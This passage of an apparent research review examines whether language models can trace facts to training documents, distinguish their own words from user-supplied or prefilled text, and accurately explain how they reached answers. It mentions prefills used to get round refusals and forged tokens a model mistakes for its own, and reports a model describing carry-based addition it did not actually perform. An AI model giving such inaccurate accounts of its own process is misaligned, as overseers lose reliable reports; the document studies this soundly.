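The main results come from 4,832 pairs of scientific papers, Wikipedia pages and forum posts that were new to the model. The model saw one document from each pair once. That document's log-likelihood rose by an average of 0.0221 per token more than its partner's, which makes each token about 2.2% more probable. It gained more than its partner in 85.4% of pairs, so the effect is not due to chance.

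It is also too small and variable to identify most individual documents. When the researchers compared each inserted document with all the documents left out, not only its partner, the AUC was 0.767. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the documents left out, the test caught only 3.8% of the inserted ones. If one candidate document in 500 had been in the training data, more than 99 of every 100 flagged documents would be false alarms. Even this test relied on the comparison model, which an outsider wouldn't have. Without it, the best of the usual scores had an AUC of 0.566.

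A paper may become more probable to a model because the model trained on similar ones, which is part of why the source of a fact is hard to identify. Scientific papers that the researchers never inserted became more probable by 0.0421 per token, apparently because the model had trained on so many other papers. Inserting a particular paper added only 0.0232 to this. The gain from insertion also faded, and documents inserted in the first sixth of the stage kept at most 21% of their initial gain by the end.

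Training on a collection is much easier to detect. With the comparison model, 13 matched pairs were enough to detect it 80% of the time. Repetition also makes detection easier. The average effect grew in proportion to the number of copies, up to 32. At the same false-alarm rate, the share of papers detected rose from 6% with one copy to 41% with four and 79% with eight. These rates are rough because there were only about 100 pairs for each number of copies above one.

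Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, found much less benefit from repetition. He took sentences of 10 to 16 words from the middle of six novels and counted their exact copies in OLMo 2's training data. He then tested whether likelihood could separate these sentences from others with no exact copy in that data, most of which he had made by changing one word.

| Exact copies in the training data | AUC |
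|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | 0.66 |
| 10 to 99 | 0.59 |
| 100 to 999 | 0.57 |
| about 1,200 (median of twelve famous lines) | 0.83 |

The score doesn't rise between 1 copy and 1,000. It is higher for the famous lines, but there are only twelve, and lines that are common in one collection of web text are also common in others. Nik Khah therefore couldn't separate the effect of repetition from whatever else makes a famous line predictable.

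Differences in method probably explain most of the disagreement between the two studies. Banaei and colleagues scored whole documents, often thousands of tokens long, against a nearly identical model that hadn't been trained on them. Nik Khah's test used a few words and no comparison model, so differences in how predictable the sentences were could easily hide the effect of repetition. His counts also miss copies with different punctuation or line breaks. A sentence with one exact copy may have had many near-copies, which would make the first three groups more alike than they look. He also compared each sentence's likelihood in two model families with different training data. Sentences were slightly more probable in the family trained on them more often, but this explained less than 1% of the variation.

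Reciting a text doesn't prove that a model was trained on it, either. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, found 50-token sequences that a model could complete word for word when given the first half. They deleted every exact copy of these sequences from the training data and trained a new model from scratch, which still completed about 40% of them. Some of the completed sequences had near-duplicates in the remaining data or shared shorter fragments with it, and others followed a predictable pattern such as counting. When the researchers also removed partial matches, the figure fell to about 1%. Whether a text was "in the training data" therefore depends on how close a match has to be to count.

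These results limit what anyone can conclude from likelihood, but they don't prove that a model has no internal trace of its sources. Likelihood reduces the model's response to a document to one number, which mostly reflects how predictable the text is. Banaei and colleagues didn't test methods that use the model's internal activity or its gradients, which describe how training on a text would change its parameters. A model could also link a fact to a title in a way that has little effect on the document's likelihood and appears only when someone asks for the title. Still, if one reading changes a model this little, an ordinary model probably can't identify the one document that taught it a fact.

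### Which texts changed the answer?

Researchers could establish that a text caused a model to hold a fact by training the model again without it. For a large model this costs far too much to do even once. Influence functions estimate the result instead. Each training text pushes the model's parameters in a particular direction, given by its gradient. If a training text and the sentence "The bridge opened in 1932" push the parameters in similar directions, then training on the text makes the sentence more probable. The standard estimate is a product of the two gradients:

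influence ≈ gradient of the answer × H⁻¹ × gradient of the training text

The Hessian, H, describes how the effect of changing one parameter depends on changes to the others. It is far too large to compute for a language model, so every practical method approximates it.

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, applied such a method, TrackStar, to a model with 8 billion parameters and its full training set of 365 million web passages. TrackStar corrects each gradient, compresses it to about 65,000 numbers and scales it to a standard length, so that a few texts with unusually large gradients don't dominate every result. In their tests, the earlier method *TRAK* did much worse when it had more sentences to search. On a scale where 1 means that a sentence stating the fact always ranks first, TRAK scored 0.401 with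 300 wrong candidates per fact and 0.001 when it had to search 19.6 million sentences.

Chang and colleagues also compared TrackStar with BM25, a standard keyword search that doesn't use the model. BM25 was better at finding passages that state the fact, and TrackStar was better at finding passages that made the model more likely to give the answer. Many of the influential passages also stated the fact, but others only reinforced a common name or the expected type of answer, such as a country. The passages that cause an answer therefore overlap only partly with those that support it, although the overlap was greater in larger models and after more training.

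To check influence, the researchers gave the finished model one more training step on a passage and measured how much more probable the answer became. The passage's effect on the finished model may differ from its effect during the original training, but this test still provides direct evidence of an effect, which keyword search and OLMoTrace cannot. All of these methods require the training data. If a model could name its own sources, users would not have to search that data.

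### Teaching a model to cite its training data

Ordinary training gives a model little information about where a fact came from, so researchers have tried adding the source to the text itself. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, labelled each of 100,000 short documents about fictional people. For example, a document about people named Austin, Brown, Johnston and Goodwin had the label "bro-goo-aus-joh". They trained TinyLlama, an open 1.1-billion-parameter model, on the labelled documents. They then taught it to answer questions about half of the documents and cite a label with each answer, and tested it on questions about the other half. The model could output only existing labels, so it could cite the wrong document but not an invented one.

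The position of the label made a large difference. A label at the start or end of a document hardly helped the model cite documents from the second half. The researchers suspect that the model linked the label to the document as a whole rather than to each fact in it. Repeating the label after every sentence worked much better, but it added about 80% more text to the training data and made the model worse at predicting ordinary English. A label at the end also worked if, after answering, the model wrote out the rest of the document until it reached the label.

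With repeated labels, the model answered 88.8% of the questions about the second half correctly and cited the right document for 47.3% of those. The labels contained parts of surnames, so a question about Lora Johnston hinted at the label. With random eight-digit numbers as labels, the model cited the right document 39.8% of the time, so most of its success didn't depend on these hints. To cite correctly, it also needed to see each document several times, with the sentences in a different order each time. Repeating the facts in other documents improved its answers but not its citations.

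Each fact in this experiment appeared in only one document, and the people were fictional, so the document that supported an answer was also the one the model had learned it from. Real facts appear in many texts, and most real documents are longer and less uniform than those in the experiment.

### Cite Pretrain

Huang and colleagues tried the idea on real documents (Wikipedia articles, web pages and scientific papers) and on invented ones that the models could not have seen before. They used each document's title as its label. The texts totaled about 390 million tokens.

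In passive indexing, the researchers added the title at the end of each section of text and trained the model on the result. In active indexing, they also used language models to write questions and answers about the documents, in two directions:

- From source to fact, the question names a document and asks about something in it.
- From fact to source, the answer combines facts from several documents and names the source of each one.

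These questions and answers came to seven times as much text as the documents. Afterwards, the researchers taught every model to answer with citations, and allowed it to cite only titles in the collection. The table shows the percentage of Qwen2.5-7B's citations that were correct. A citation counted as correct for Wikipedia and web pages if the document supported the claim, and for the other two if it matched the document the question came from.

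| Source of the questions | No indexing | Passive indexing | Active indexing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 20.0% | 24.1% | 30.9% |
| Web pages | 5.9% | 8.9% | 29.3% |
| Scientific papers | 0.6% | 2.4% | 32.6% |
| Invented documents | 0.9% | 2.4% | 24.4% |

Qwen's largest gain over passive indexing was 30.2 percentage points, on scientific papers. Llama-3.1-8B gained even more on them, rising from 3.6% to 39.3%. But even with active indexing, about two-thirds of Qwen's citations were wrong, and no model in the main tests scored above 40.9%. The scores for papers and invented documents may be slightly too low, because in a check on the invented documents, 7% of the answers cited a different document that also supported them.

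Training on fact-to-source questions alone worked better than training on source-to-fact questions alone (30.8% against 23.6% on scientific papers). Training on both usually worked best, but it also gave the model about twice as much extra text. Citations were still improving when the extra text reached 16 times the length of the documents.

Another test shows why adding titles isn't enough. Given the full text of an invented document, a model with passive indexing named the document's title 27.0% of the time. Training on the same text for longer raised this to 74.6%. But when the model had only a question and its own answer, it named the right title 7.8% of the time, and the longer training lowered this to 6.0%. As in the experiment by Khalifa and colleagues, the model had learned to match titles to documents but not to individual facts. With active indexing, the model named the right title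 95.2% of the time from the full text and 54.2% of the time from a question and its own answer.

### Memory of a source, or one more fact?

A model sometimes cites a title because it sounds relevant. When asked how Boston was addressing the digital divide, one model cited "Integrative Technologies in Smart City Infrastructure" instead of the document on Boston's infrastructure that contained the answer. Huang and colleagues tested how much of the correct citation such guessing could explain by ranking all 6,822 titles of the invented documents by how similar they were in meaning to each question and its answer. The correct title ranked 208th on average. The model's citations were correct 55.9% of the time when the correct title ranked near the top, and still about 40% of the time when many other titles were a better match. The model had therefore learned real links between facts and titles.

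A model can link a fact to a document's title without having learned the fact from that document, and the results for scientific papers suggest that this happens often. Active indexing raised correct citations from 0.6% to 32.6%, but the accuracy score for the answers rose only from 65.9 to 66.6. The model could apparently give most of these answers before it saw the labelled papers, so it must have learned many of the facts before it learned the titles. When it cites one of these papers, the paper contains the fact, but the model may not have learned the fact from it.

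The invented documents come closer to a fair test, because the model can't have known their contents beforehand. Even here, the document the model names may not be the text it learned the fact from. Answer accuracy was 31.9% with active indexing, up from 24.8% with passive indexing. The researchers think this is probably because the model was trained on the facts in more varied forms. If so, it learned some facts only from the generated questions and answers, but it cites the original document for them.

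Huang and colleagues argue that active indexing aligns citations with "the model's true training history". Their scores measure whether the cited document supports the claim or matches the expected one, not how much it influenced the model. If they had attached the wrong titles throughout training, the model would presumably have learned to cite those just as well. Similarly, a woman may know which lake she learned to swim in only because her parents told her, and if they misremembered, she will name the wrong one.

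To separate the two possibilities, researchers could teach a model an invented fact from an unlabelled document until it stated the fact reliably, and then train it on a labelled document that repeats the fact. If the model named the labelled document when asked where it learned the fact, it would be reporting which title goes with the fact. To report where it learned the fact, it would have to distinguish the text that taught it the fact from one that only repeated it. Neither Khalifa and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues trained their models to do this.

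## Can a model tell its own words from someone else's?

Suppose a user asks a model to plan a trip but doesn't mention a budget, and the model assumes $2,000. Twenty messages later, the user asks whether a hotel is affordable. If the model mistakes the $2,000 for something the user said, it will treat its own guess as confirmed. The same can happen when a model writes a guess into its notes and later reads the notes as evidence. In both cases, the guess seems to have an independent source even though there is no new evidence for it.

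In principle, a model can avoid this mistake because markers in the conversation show which turns are the user's and which are its own. But the model may fail to use the markers, and they are wrong when someone has written a prefill into its turn. Researchers have tested both situations.

### Word pairs

*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) adapts a psychological test of whether people can tell what they perceived from what they imagined. Each trial uses a pair of words. In half of the trials, the user's message supplies both words and the model repeats the second. In the other half, the second word is blank and the model makes one up. The model must then label the second word "external" if the user supplied it and "internal" if the model made it up. The paper tests six open models: four versions of Google's Gemma 3 with 12 or 27 billion parameters,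 and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 16x17B.

In the first experiment, the models judged each word almost at once, either in the same reply or two messages later. All six correctly labelled 100% of their own words, but most were biased towards answering "internal", which makes that result less impressive. When Gemma 3 12B gave its judgement in a separate message, it correctly labelled only 47.9% of the words supplied by the user and labelled the rest as its own. Llama 3.3 did much better, correctly labelling 94.4% of the supplied words in a single reply and 100% in separate messages.

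Some of these mistakes began when a model wrote a different word instead of copying the supplied one. Gemma 3 12B did this in 63.2% of trials when it had to do everything in one reply, and in 10.4% when the steps came in separate messages. If the user supplies "pillow" and the model writes "blanket", then "internal" is arguably the right label for "blanket", but the scoring counted it as wrong. For correctly copied words, the researchers' statistical analysis put labelling accuracy above 95% in four of the six models. But copying errors do not explain all of Gemma 3 12B's mistakes, because even with separate messages it correctly labelled only 53.5% of the words it had copied correctly.

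### After a delay

In the second experiment, each model first worked through all 10 or 20 pairs. The researchers then showed it the first word of each pair and asked whether the second had been external or internal. They ran 200 such conversations with each model in each condition. In some conditions, they also told the model in every message whether its last answer was right.

| Delayed test | Own words labelled correctly | Supplied words labelled correctly | Average |
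|---|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 38.5% | 76.3% | 57.4% |
| With feedback | 56.7% | 56.5% | 56.6% |

Without feedback, the models did worse on their own words, which had been easier in the first experiment. Ranjan and colleagues relate this reversal to the theory that people recognise perceived things by their richer sensory detail. A change in bias is a simpler explanation. The models labelled 76.3% of the supplied words "external", but also 61.5% of their own. For most models, d′ was close to zero, so they could hardly tell the two sources apart. One version of Gemma 3 27B labelled all of its own words "external" in 376 of 400 conversations, and all "internal" in the other 24. Llama 3.3 was the exception, with a d′ of 2.01 after 10 pairs and 1.62 after 20.

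These failures are surprising because the conversation contained everything needed to answer. A person with the transcript could score 100% by finding the first word and checking whether the user's message had a word or a blank after it. The models had to do this search without writing anything down, since their replies contained only the label and a confidence rating. Their own earlier replies wouldn't have helped, because those contained the second word in both kinds of trial. A model that could first quote the original message would probably do much better.

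Some models may also have lacked access to the whole conversation. The researchers used Ollama's default context length, the amount of text a model can access at once. *Context length*, a page of Ollama's documentation, gives defaults from about 4,000 to 256,000 tokens, depending on the computer's graphics memory. The longest conversations might not have fitted within the shortest default.

### Feedback and confidence

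Feedback removed the difference between own and supplied words but left average accuracy slightly lower. It also made the models more likely to miscopy the supplied words. The effect varied widely between models. After 10 pairs, feedback raised Llama 3.3's d′ from 2.01 to 2.28, but Gemma 3 12B's fell to −0.95. A negative d′ means the model labelled its own words "external" more often than it did the supplied ones.

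Ranjan and colleagues call this an inversion, and a score so far below zero suggests that the model had some information about the source but attached the wrong label to it. A model could also score below zero by repeating the correct label from the last feedback message. Each conversation tested equal numbers of own and supplied words, so a word was slightly more likely to differ in source from the one before it than to match it. After 10 pairs, a model that repeated the last label would be right about 44% of the time. If the order was random, this would give a d′ of only about −0.3, so it can't be the whole explanation.

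In the immediate test, the models were more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, but in the delayed test the average difference was only 0.001 points on a six-point scale. They were slightly more confident in right answers without feedback and slightly less confident in them with it. For Llama 3.3 after 10 pairs with feedback, confidence separated right labels from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.34, well below chance, partly because the model was more confident about one source than the other. Among supplied words alone, feedback made its confidence a better guide to whether it was right.

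People make some of the same mistakes. In an earlier study with the same word lists, people tended to mistake words they had imagined for words they had seen. For imagined words, they were as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. But people usually score well above chance on such tests, and they have to rely on memory. The models made similar errors with all or most of the list still in the conversation, so the cause is probably different.

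### A planted word

The markers label a prefill as the model's own words, even though someone else wrote it. Users sometimes write prefills to get around a model's refusals, and developers train models to resist this.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude models a sentence, such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall", and asked for the word that came to mind. He replaced the answer with a random word, such as "bread", and then asked the model whether it had meant to say that or had said it by accident. The models typically answered, correctly, that it was an accident.

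This alone is not evidence of self-knowledge, because anyone reading the exchange would guess that "bread" was a mistake. Lindsey therefore used concept injection, which adds a concept's pattern of activity to a model's internal state. To find the pattern for bread, he recorded the model's activity just before it replied to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activity for 100 other words. He then reran the exchange, adding the pattern while the model was processing the sentence, before it reached the planted word. The text was the same as before, but Claude Opus 4.1 was now more likely to accept "bread" as intended. It also made up a reason why the sentence had brought bread to mind.

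Lindsey used three controls:

- He injected the pattern for an unrelated word, to check whether any disturbance would have the same effect. The matching word reduced the number of denials by more.
- He injected the matching pattern after the planted word, while the model was processing the question about it. This did not have a similar effect.
- He asked the model to repeat the sentence, to find out whether the injection had overwritten the text.

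Lindsey compared nine Claude models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Opus 4.1. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 showed the largest effect, and many of the others showed a smaller one. For each model, he reported the best result from many combinations of layer and injection strength, each tested on 50 sentences and planted words. The results therefore reflect favourable conditions, and the effect would be smaller at a typical setting.

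The experiment shows that the model's answer depends on its internal state before the planted word. Lindsey suggests that the model compares the word with its earlier prediction of what it would say, which he calls an intention. But the injection may instead have made the sentence seem related to bread. In that case, the model could go back to the sentence, work out again what it would have said, and find that "bread" fits. Lindsey recognises that models could do either or something in between. Whichever is right, the model was wrong to accept the word, because it had never chosen it. Its report followed its internal state, as the models' source reports did when Afendulev and colleagues transplanted cache entries.

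### Noticing an injected thought

Lindsey also told models that he might inject a "thought" and asked whether they detected one. At the best setting, Opus 4.1 reported the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the publicly released models reported one. The injections did not make Opus 4.1 more likely to say yes to unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, so the result wasn't just a bias towards agreeing.

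In another test, he injected a concept while the model was processing an unrelated sentence. The model could often name the concept when he asked what word it was thinking about, and it could still repeat the sentence when asked. All the models did both much more often than chance, although for the Opus models this depended heavily on being told to answer immediately. The task resembles reality monitoring, since the model has to keep an internally produced concept separate from the text in front of it.

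In Opus 4.1, these two abilities were strongest when Lindsey injected the concept about two-thirds of the way through the model's layers. The effect on planted words was strongest when the injection was just past halfway, and absent when it was at two-thirds. The model therefore seems to use different mechanisms to check a word against its earlier state and to report a concept it is currently processing.

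### Prefills that sound plausible

Most real prefills are harder to spot than the word "bread" after a sentence about a painting. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) compared how well eight models detected prefills that contradicted their preferences. For each model, the researchers selected two-option questions on which it consistently chose the same answer, then wrote a prefill that chose the other. In one version of the test, they told the model that someone might have inserted text into its earlier turns and asked it to answer "me" or "not me". Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9% to 35% of the prefills that opposed its preferences and never flagged its own text.

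The model's balanced accuracy is 67.5% at the upper figure and 54.5% at the lower one, which is not much better than guessing. Its reports that someone tampered with its words are very likely true, but its reports that the words are its own are weak evidence, because it also gives them for most prefills.

Africa, Souly and colleagues describe the ability in *Prefill awareness* as shallow, inconsistent across models and datasets, and rarely apparent in ordinary conversation unless someone asks. In the trip budget case, a user who doesn't suspect that the model has confused its guess with something the user said has no reason to ask.

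### Confidence in its own text

A model might also treat its own words differently without reporting any difference. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for such an effect in the model's predictions of the next token. They measured entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability over many possible tokens:

H = −Σ p log p

The sum runs over all possible next tokens, and p is the probability of each. With natural logarithms, entropy is measured in nats. It is 0 if the model is certain of the next token, 0.69 with two equally likely tokens, and 2.30 with ten.

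Chat-trained models had 3 to 4 times lower entropy on their own replies than on text from elsewhere. For Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the median was 0.02 nats on its own chat replies and 1.74 nats on web pages. But web pages differ from chat replies in many ways besides who wrote them, so these figures overstate the effect of authorship.

To isolate the effect of authorship, the researchers had five models answer the same 20 questions, such as what causes earthquakes, and then had each model process all five sets of answers. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. This can't be because one model wrote more predictable text, since its answers would then have had the lowest entropy for every model. The effect was much smaller than in the comparison with web pages. Models with about 70 billion parameters had entropy 0.1 to 0.4 nats lower on their own text than on other models' text,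 and models with about 2 billion parameters showed essentially no difference.

The difference also depends on training. The researchers followed OLMo-3 32B through four stages:

1. After its main training, on predicting text, the model showed essentially no difference between its own text and others'.
2. After training on example conversations, entropy was lower on its own text, but only when the text was in the assistant's turn.
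3. After training on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, entropy was also lower on its own text in the user's turn and without any chat markers.
4. Training on tasks with checkable answers widened the difference.

The second and third stages train a model on replies it does not produce during that training. The effect can therefore develop without the model practising on its own output, which surprised the researchers.

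They suggest that part of the explanation is surprise. The surprise of a token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave it beforehand, and on average it equals the entropy if the model draws the token from its own predictions. The researchers added single tokens to fixed contexts and measured how entropy changed from H to H′. The results roughly fitted a straight line:

(H′ − H) / H ≈ a × (S − H) / H + β

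Here S is the surprise of the added token, a is how strongly entropy responds to unexpected surprise, and β is the proportional change in entropy when the token is exactly as surprising as expected. For example, if H is 1 nat and S is 2 nats, the token is 100% more surprising than expected, and entropy changes by a + β times its starting value. The value of a was similar in all conditions, but β was strongly negative in chat format and close to zero elsewhere. In chat, the model therefore became more certain even after a token that was as surprising as expected. Artificially raising or lowering the model's internal representation of surprise raised or lowered its entropy, which is evidence of a causal link.

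Asvin G. and Lindsey describe the lower entropy as implicit recognition. The term fits the comparison between models, but the surprise mechanism doesn't require the model to represent who wrote the text. If another writer's text were equally unsurprising to the model, this mechanism would lower the model's entropy in the same way.

### When the model is asked

In the same study, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct could sometimes say that its reply contained a prefill. The researchers told it there was a 50% chance that someone else had written the beginning of its reply. They then asked it to answer a question, typically one like "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and to say whether its reply had been prefilled. The chat-trained model usually chose one of a few foods, while the version without chat training varied much more. A prefill that began "Haggis is" therefore tended to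 conflict with the food the chat-trained model would have chosen. Such prefills raised the model's entropy and could also lead it to answer "prefilled".

The researchers then edited the model's key-value cache, the stored record of how it has processed earlier text. In one test, the model freely chose a food and correctly reported that there was no prefill. The researchers then replaced the cache entries for the question with entries from a similar question that asked the model to describe haggis, and the model falsely reported a prefill. They could produce this error in all eight subjects they tried, including sports and inventions, though the timing of the swap mattered in some.

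The researchers also did the reverse. In five subjects where the model reliably detected short prefills, it gave "prefilled" a probability of 0.56 to 0.99. When they swapped in the cache entries from the question that matched the prefill, that probability fell below 0.01 in four subjects and to 0.16 in the fifth. The swap worked even when the model had finished its answer and was about to assess it. The model therefore makes the comparison when it assesses the answer, rather than relying on a judgement it stored while answering.

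Asvin G. and Lindsey interpret this as a comparison between the answer and a stored intention. However, the new cache entries came from a question about haggis. If the model processes "Describe haggis" and then an answer about pizza, it can infer from the text alone that something is wrong, as an outside reader would, without remembering what it had intended to say. Lindsey's experiment with "bread" is better evidence of a stored intention, because the sentence used there never mentioned bread.

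The two kinds of recognition nevertheless seem to use different mechanisms. The researchers split the effect of the cache swap into the part that involved the model's representations of entropy and surprise and the part that didn't. The first part alone didn't change the verdict, while the second reproduced the full effect. The verdict therefore didn't depend on the signal that changed the model's confidence, at least in this model and with these questions.

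This could explain why earlier studies of self-recognition seemed to conflict. According to Asvin G. and Lindsey, one study found that models used as judges preferred text that was predictable to them, regardless of who wrote it. Another found that predictability was a poor guide to which texts Llama-3-8B-Instruct identified as its own. Both findings can be right if preferences and explicit judgements draw on different signals.

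The split also makes "the model knows that it wrote this" ambiguous, since it might mean that the model processes its own text differently or that it can correctly answer a question about who wrote the text. Only the second would count as a belief about authorship under the working definition from the start of this report, because lower entropy does not by itself predict what the model will answer. A researcher who measured only entropy could therefore credit a model with knowledge that it can't report or use in reasoning about its sources, while asking the model without measuring entropy could miss a difference that affects everything it writes next.

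### Recognising a style and remembering an act

Even when a model correctly judges whether it wrote some words, it may not be remembering writing them. At each step, the model outputs probabilities, and a separate procedure draws a token from them. The model then receives that token as input, just as it would receive a planted one. Its later internal states depend on which tokens it received, not on how those tokens were chosen. If someone planted the same tokens that the procedure would have drawn, the model's internal states would be the same, apart from rounding errors, and no test of those states could tell the two cases apart.

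A model can therefore judge at most whether it would have written something, and infer from this whether it did. This inference can fail when random sampling picks an unlikely word, because the model may then mistake its own word for someone else's. A forger who knows the model well can also insert words that the model will mistake for its own. Unlike a person, who can remember saying something out of character, the model has no separate record of having done so.

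The inference can still be reliable for long texts. Another writer might match the model's most likely choice for one word, but is very unlikely to do so for hundreds. The model's predictions before each word are also still in its cache, so it may be able to use something like a memory of what it was going to say. Even if the text matched those predictions, the model would still have to infer that it wrote the text.

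Recognising a style helps a model judge only some evidence. If a model reads a report by another copy of itself, the familiar style is a sign that the two may share the same mistakes. But style can't show who set the budget for a trip, because either the user or the model could easily have written "The budget is $2,000." Only the record of who wrote which message can show whose figure it was.

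## Can a model say how it reached an answer?

The record of a conversation shows who wrote each message, but not how the model reached its answers. Suppose a model correctly answers that a baker who sells 12 loaves at $3 each earns $36. It may have multiplied 12 by 3, or it may have met this problem in training and recalled the answer. If a user asks how it got $36, it will probably describe a multiplication either way, because that is how people explain such answers. If the problem is changed to 14 loaves at $4 each, a model that multiplied can also work out the new total, while a model that recalled the answer may fail.

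### Changing the question

In a perturbation test, a researcher edits a question and checks how the model's answer changes. If the researcher raises the price of a loaf to $4, the right answer becomes $48, and a model that still answers $36 has probably recalled it. If the researcher rewords the problem but keeps the numbers, the right answer is still $36. A model that calculates should reach it again, but one that had recognised the original wording may not.

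Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, ran both tests on three reasoning models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Reasoning models write a series of steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. When the researchers prevented this, the largest model still solved about a fifth of the school mathematics problems it was given in languages such as English and Chinese. It had either remembered those answers or calculated them internally.

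For each model, the researchers took the problems it had solved at least once in ten attempts without written steps. They edited these problems and tested the model again, with and without written steps.

| Model and language | Old answer after a number changed: no steps | With steps | Right answer after rewording: no steps | With steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, English | 31% | 25% | 70% | 100% |
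| 7 billion, Swahili | 52% | 19% | 45% | 35% |
| 32 billion, English | 32% | 20% | 81% | 99% |
| 32 billion, Swahili | 37% | 22% | 83% | 92% |

When the models didn't write out their steps, they gave the old answer to about a third of the English problems. This overstates recall, because the old answer was still correct after about 10% of the edits. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models mostly recalculated. But the test with changed numbers counts only how often a model repeats the old answer, so a model that replaced $36 with another wrong number would pass. The reworded problems also kept all their numbers, and a model might recognise a familiar problem by its numbers alone. The results are evidence against these models simply looking up answers by their wording, but they can't show that a model calculated any particular answer.

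A single answer can also mix recall with calculation. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, looked for recall in individual tokens using OLMo 2 13B, a model whose training data is searchable. For each token, they took the model's 20 most probable choices and checked whether the more probable ones had also followed the preceding words more often in the training data.

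In one example, the model had to count how often the fruit "pitanga" appeared in a list. The right count was six, but the model wrote "appearing 5 times". Its predictions at that point had a correlation of 0.81 with frequencies in the training data, so it may have completed a common phrase instead of counting, though the correlation doesn't prove that the phrase caused the error. This kind of short-range recall was the strongest measured influence on up to 67% of the wrong tokens, depending on the task. Recall sometimes works better than written steps. The same model capitalised book titles correctly 87.5% of the time when it answered at once, but 26.7% when it wrote out steps.

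### A direction for reasoning

Perturbation tests infer what a model did from its answers. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked inside the model instead. A model's activity at a given layer is a list of several thousand numbers, which researchers can treat as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Hong and colleagues gave models questions that seemed to need reasoning, such as "(5+2)*3", and questions that seemed to need memory, such as the capital of the USA. They recorded the activity at the last token of each question and subtracted one average from the other:

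direction = average activity on reasoning questions − average activity on memory questions

They did this with four families of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Memory questions and reasoning questions mostly fell on opposite sides along this direction, across subjects and in both English and Chinese. In one collection of questions, a question's position along the direction closely followed OpenAI's GPT-4o's score for how much reasoning it required, with a rank correlation of 0.84 in Llama 3 8B and 0.75 in Mistral 7B. Coding problems, which need both memory and reasoning, fell near the boundary. The researchers report that pushing activity towards the reasoning side improved answers to reasoning questions, and pushing it the other way improved answers to memory questions.

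However, these labels describe the questions, and the researchers measured the activity before the model began its answer. The question "(5+2)*3" counts as reasoning even if the model has memorised that the answer is 21. The direction may therefore reflect the kind of question, which an observer could also tell by reading the question.

*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) gives a reason to take this worry seriously. Nabi gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, 200 mathematics problems and 200 trivia questions of similar length. A single direction in the model's activity separated the two groups perfectly (AUC 1.00), but a classifier that used only the words of the questions reached 0.99. The model's activity therefore added almost nothing to what the vocabulary already provided.

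Nabi also compared this model with a version that had undergone reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. A direction newly calculated for that version still separated the groups perfectly. Its cosine similarity to the old direction averaged only 0.45 (1 would mean no change in direction) and fell to 0.17 in one layer. Researchers who use such a direction as a detector should therefore recalculate it after further training. However, the perfect score is for the new direction, so it isn't evidence of how well the old one would still work. The result also comes from one small model and a single author.

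Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) raise a similar objection in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, though they studied different kinds of reasoning rather than recall. They trained a probe on the activity of Qwen3-14B to distinguish deduction, induction and inference to the best explanation, and it was 100% accurate. They then removed everything in the activity that they could predict from the source dataset, the number of answer options and the length of the reply. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance.

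They conclude that the probe had detected only the format of the task. The experiment can't support such a strong conclusion, because each kind of reasoning came from its own dataset. Removing the information that identified the dataset also removed the information that identified the kind of reasoning, so accuracy would have fallen to chance even if the model represented the three kinds separately. The experiment does show that perfect accuracy means little when every category comes from a different dataset. This objection applies less to Hong and colleagues' result, because their direction also tracked differences between questions within one dataset.

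A better test would compare questions that look alike. Researchers could train a model to memorise the answers to some invented multiplication problems, then compare its activity on these problems and on similar ones it had never seen. Any consistent difference could not come from the subject or the format.

### Adding without carrying

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers. It used attribution graphs, which map how patterns in a model's internal activity contribute to its output. For a sum such as 36 + 59, the model follows two paths at once. One estimates the size of the answer and places it somewhere in the nineties. The other uses the final digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the answer ends in exactly 5. Together they produce 95.

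When the researchers asked the model how it had reached its answer, it described the method children learn at school, adding 6 and 9 to get 15, writing down the 5 and carrying the 1. This is a correct way to add, so nothing in the explanation would make a user suspicious. The model probably learned to add by predicting the results of sums, and learned to explain addition from texts in which people explain it. Nothing in that training requires the model's explanation to match the way it adds.

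Other models may add in yet another way, which also differs from the school method. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix, a shape like a coiled spring. They propose that the models add using what they call the "Clock" algorithm, which combines two positions on the helix to get a third.

The model gave the false explanation for a sum it did without writing anything down. If a user asks it to write out the carrying before giving the total, the written digits become part of the text it reads, and it may use them to produce the answer. The same explanation could then be true.

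### How people explain their choices

People's explanations of their own choices have a similar weakness. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed evidence that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices. Some people were unaware of what had influenced them, while others were aware of it but didn't realise it had influenced them.

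Nisbett and Wilson suggested that people explain their own choices by judging which causes are plausible. A woman who turns down a job because of the low pay will correctly name the pay, but a stranger who knew about the offer could have guessed that reason. If she turned it down because the interviewer reminded her of a teacher she disliked, she might still name the pay. On this account, people explain their choices accurately when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible.

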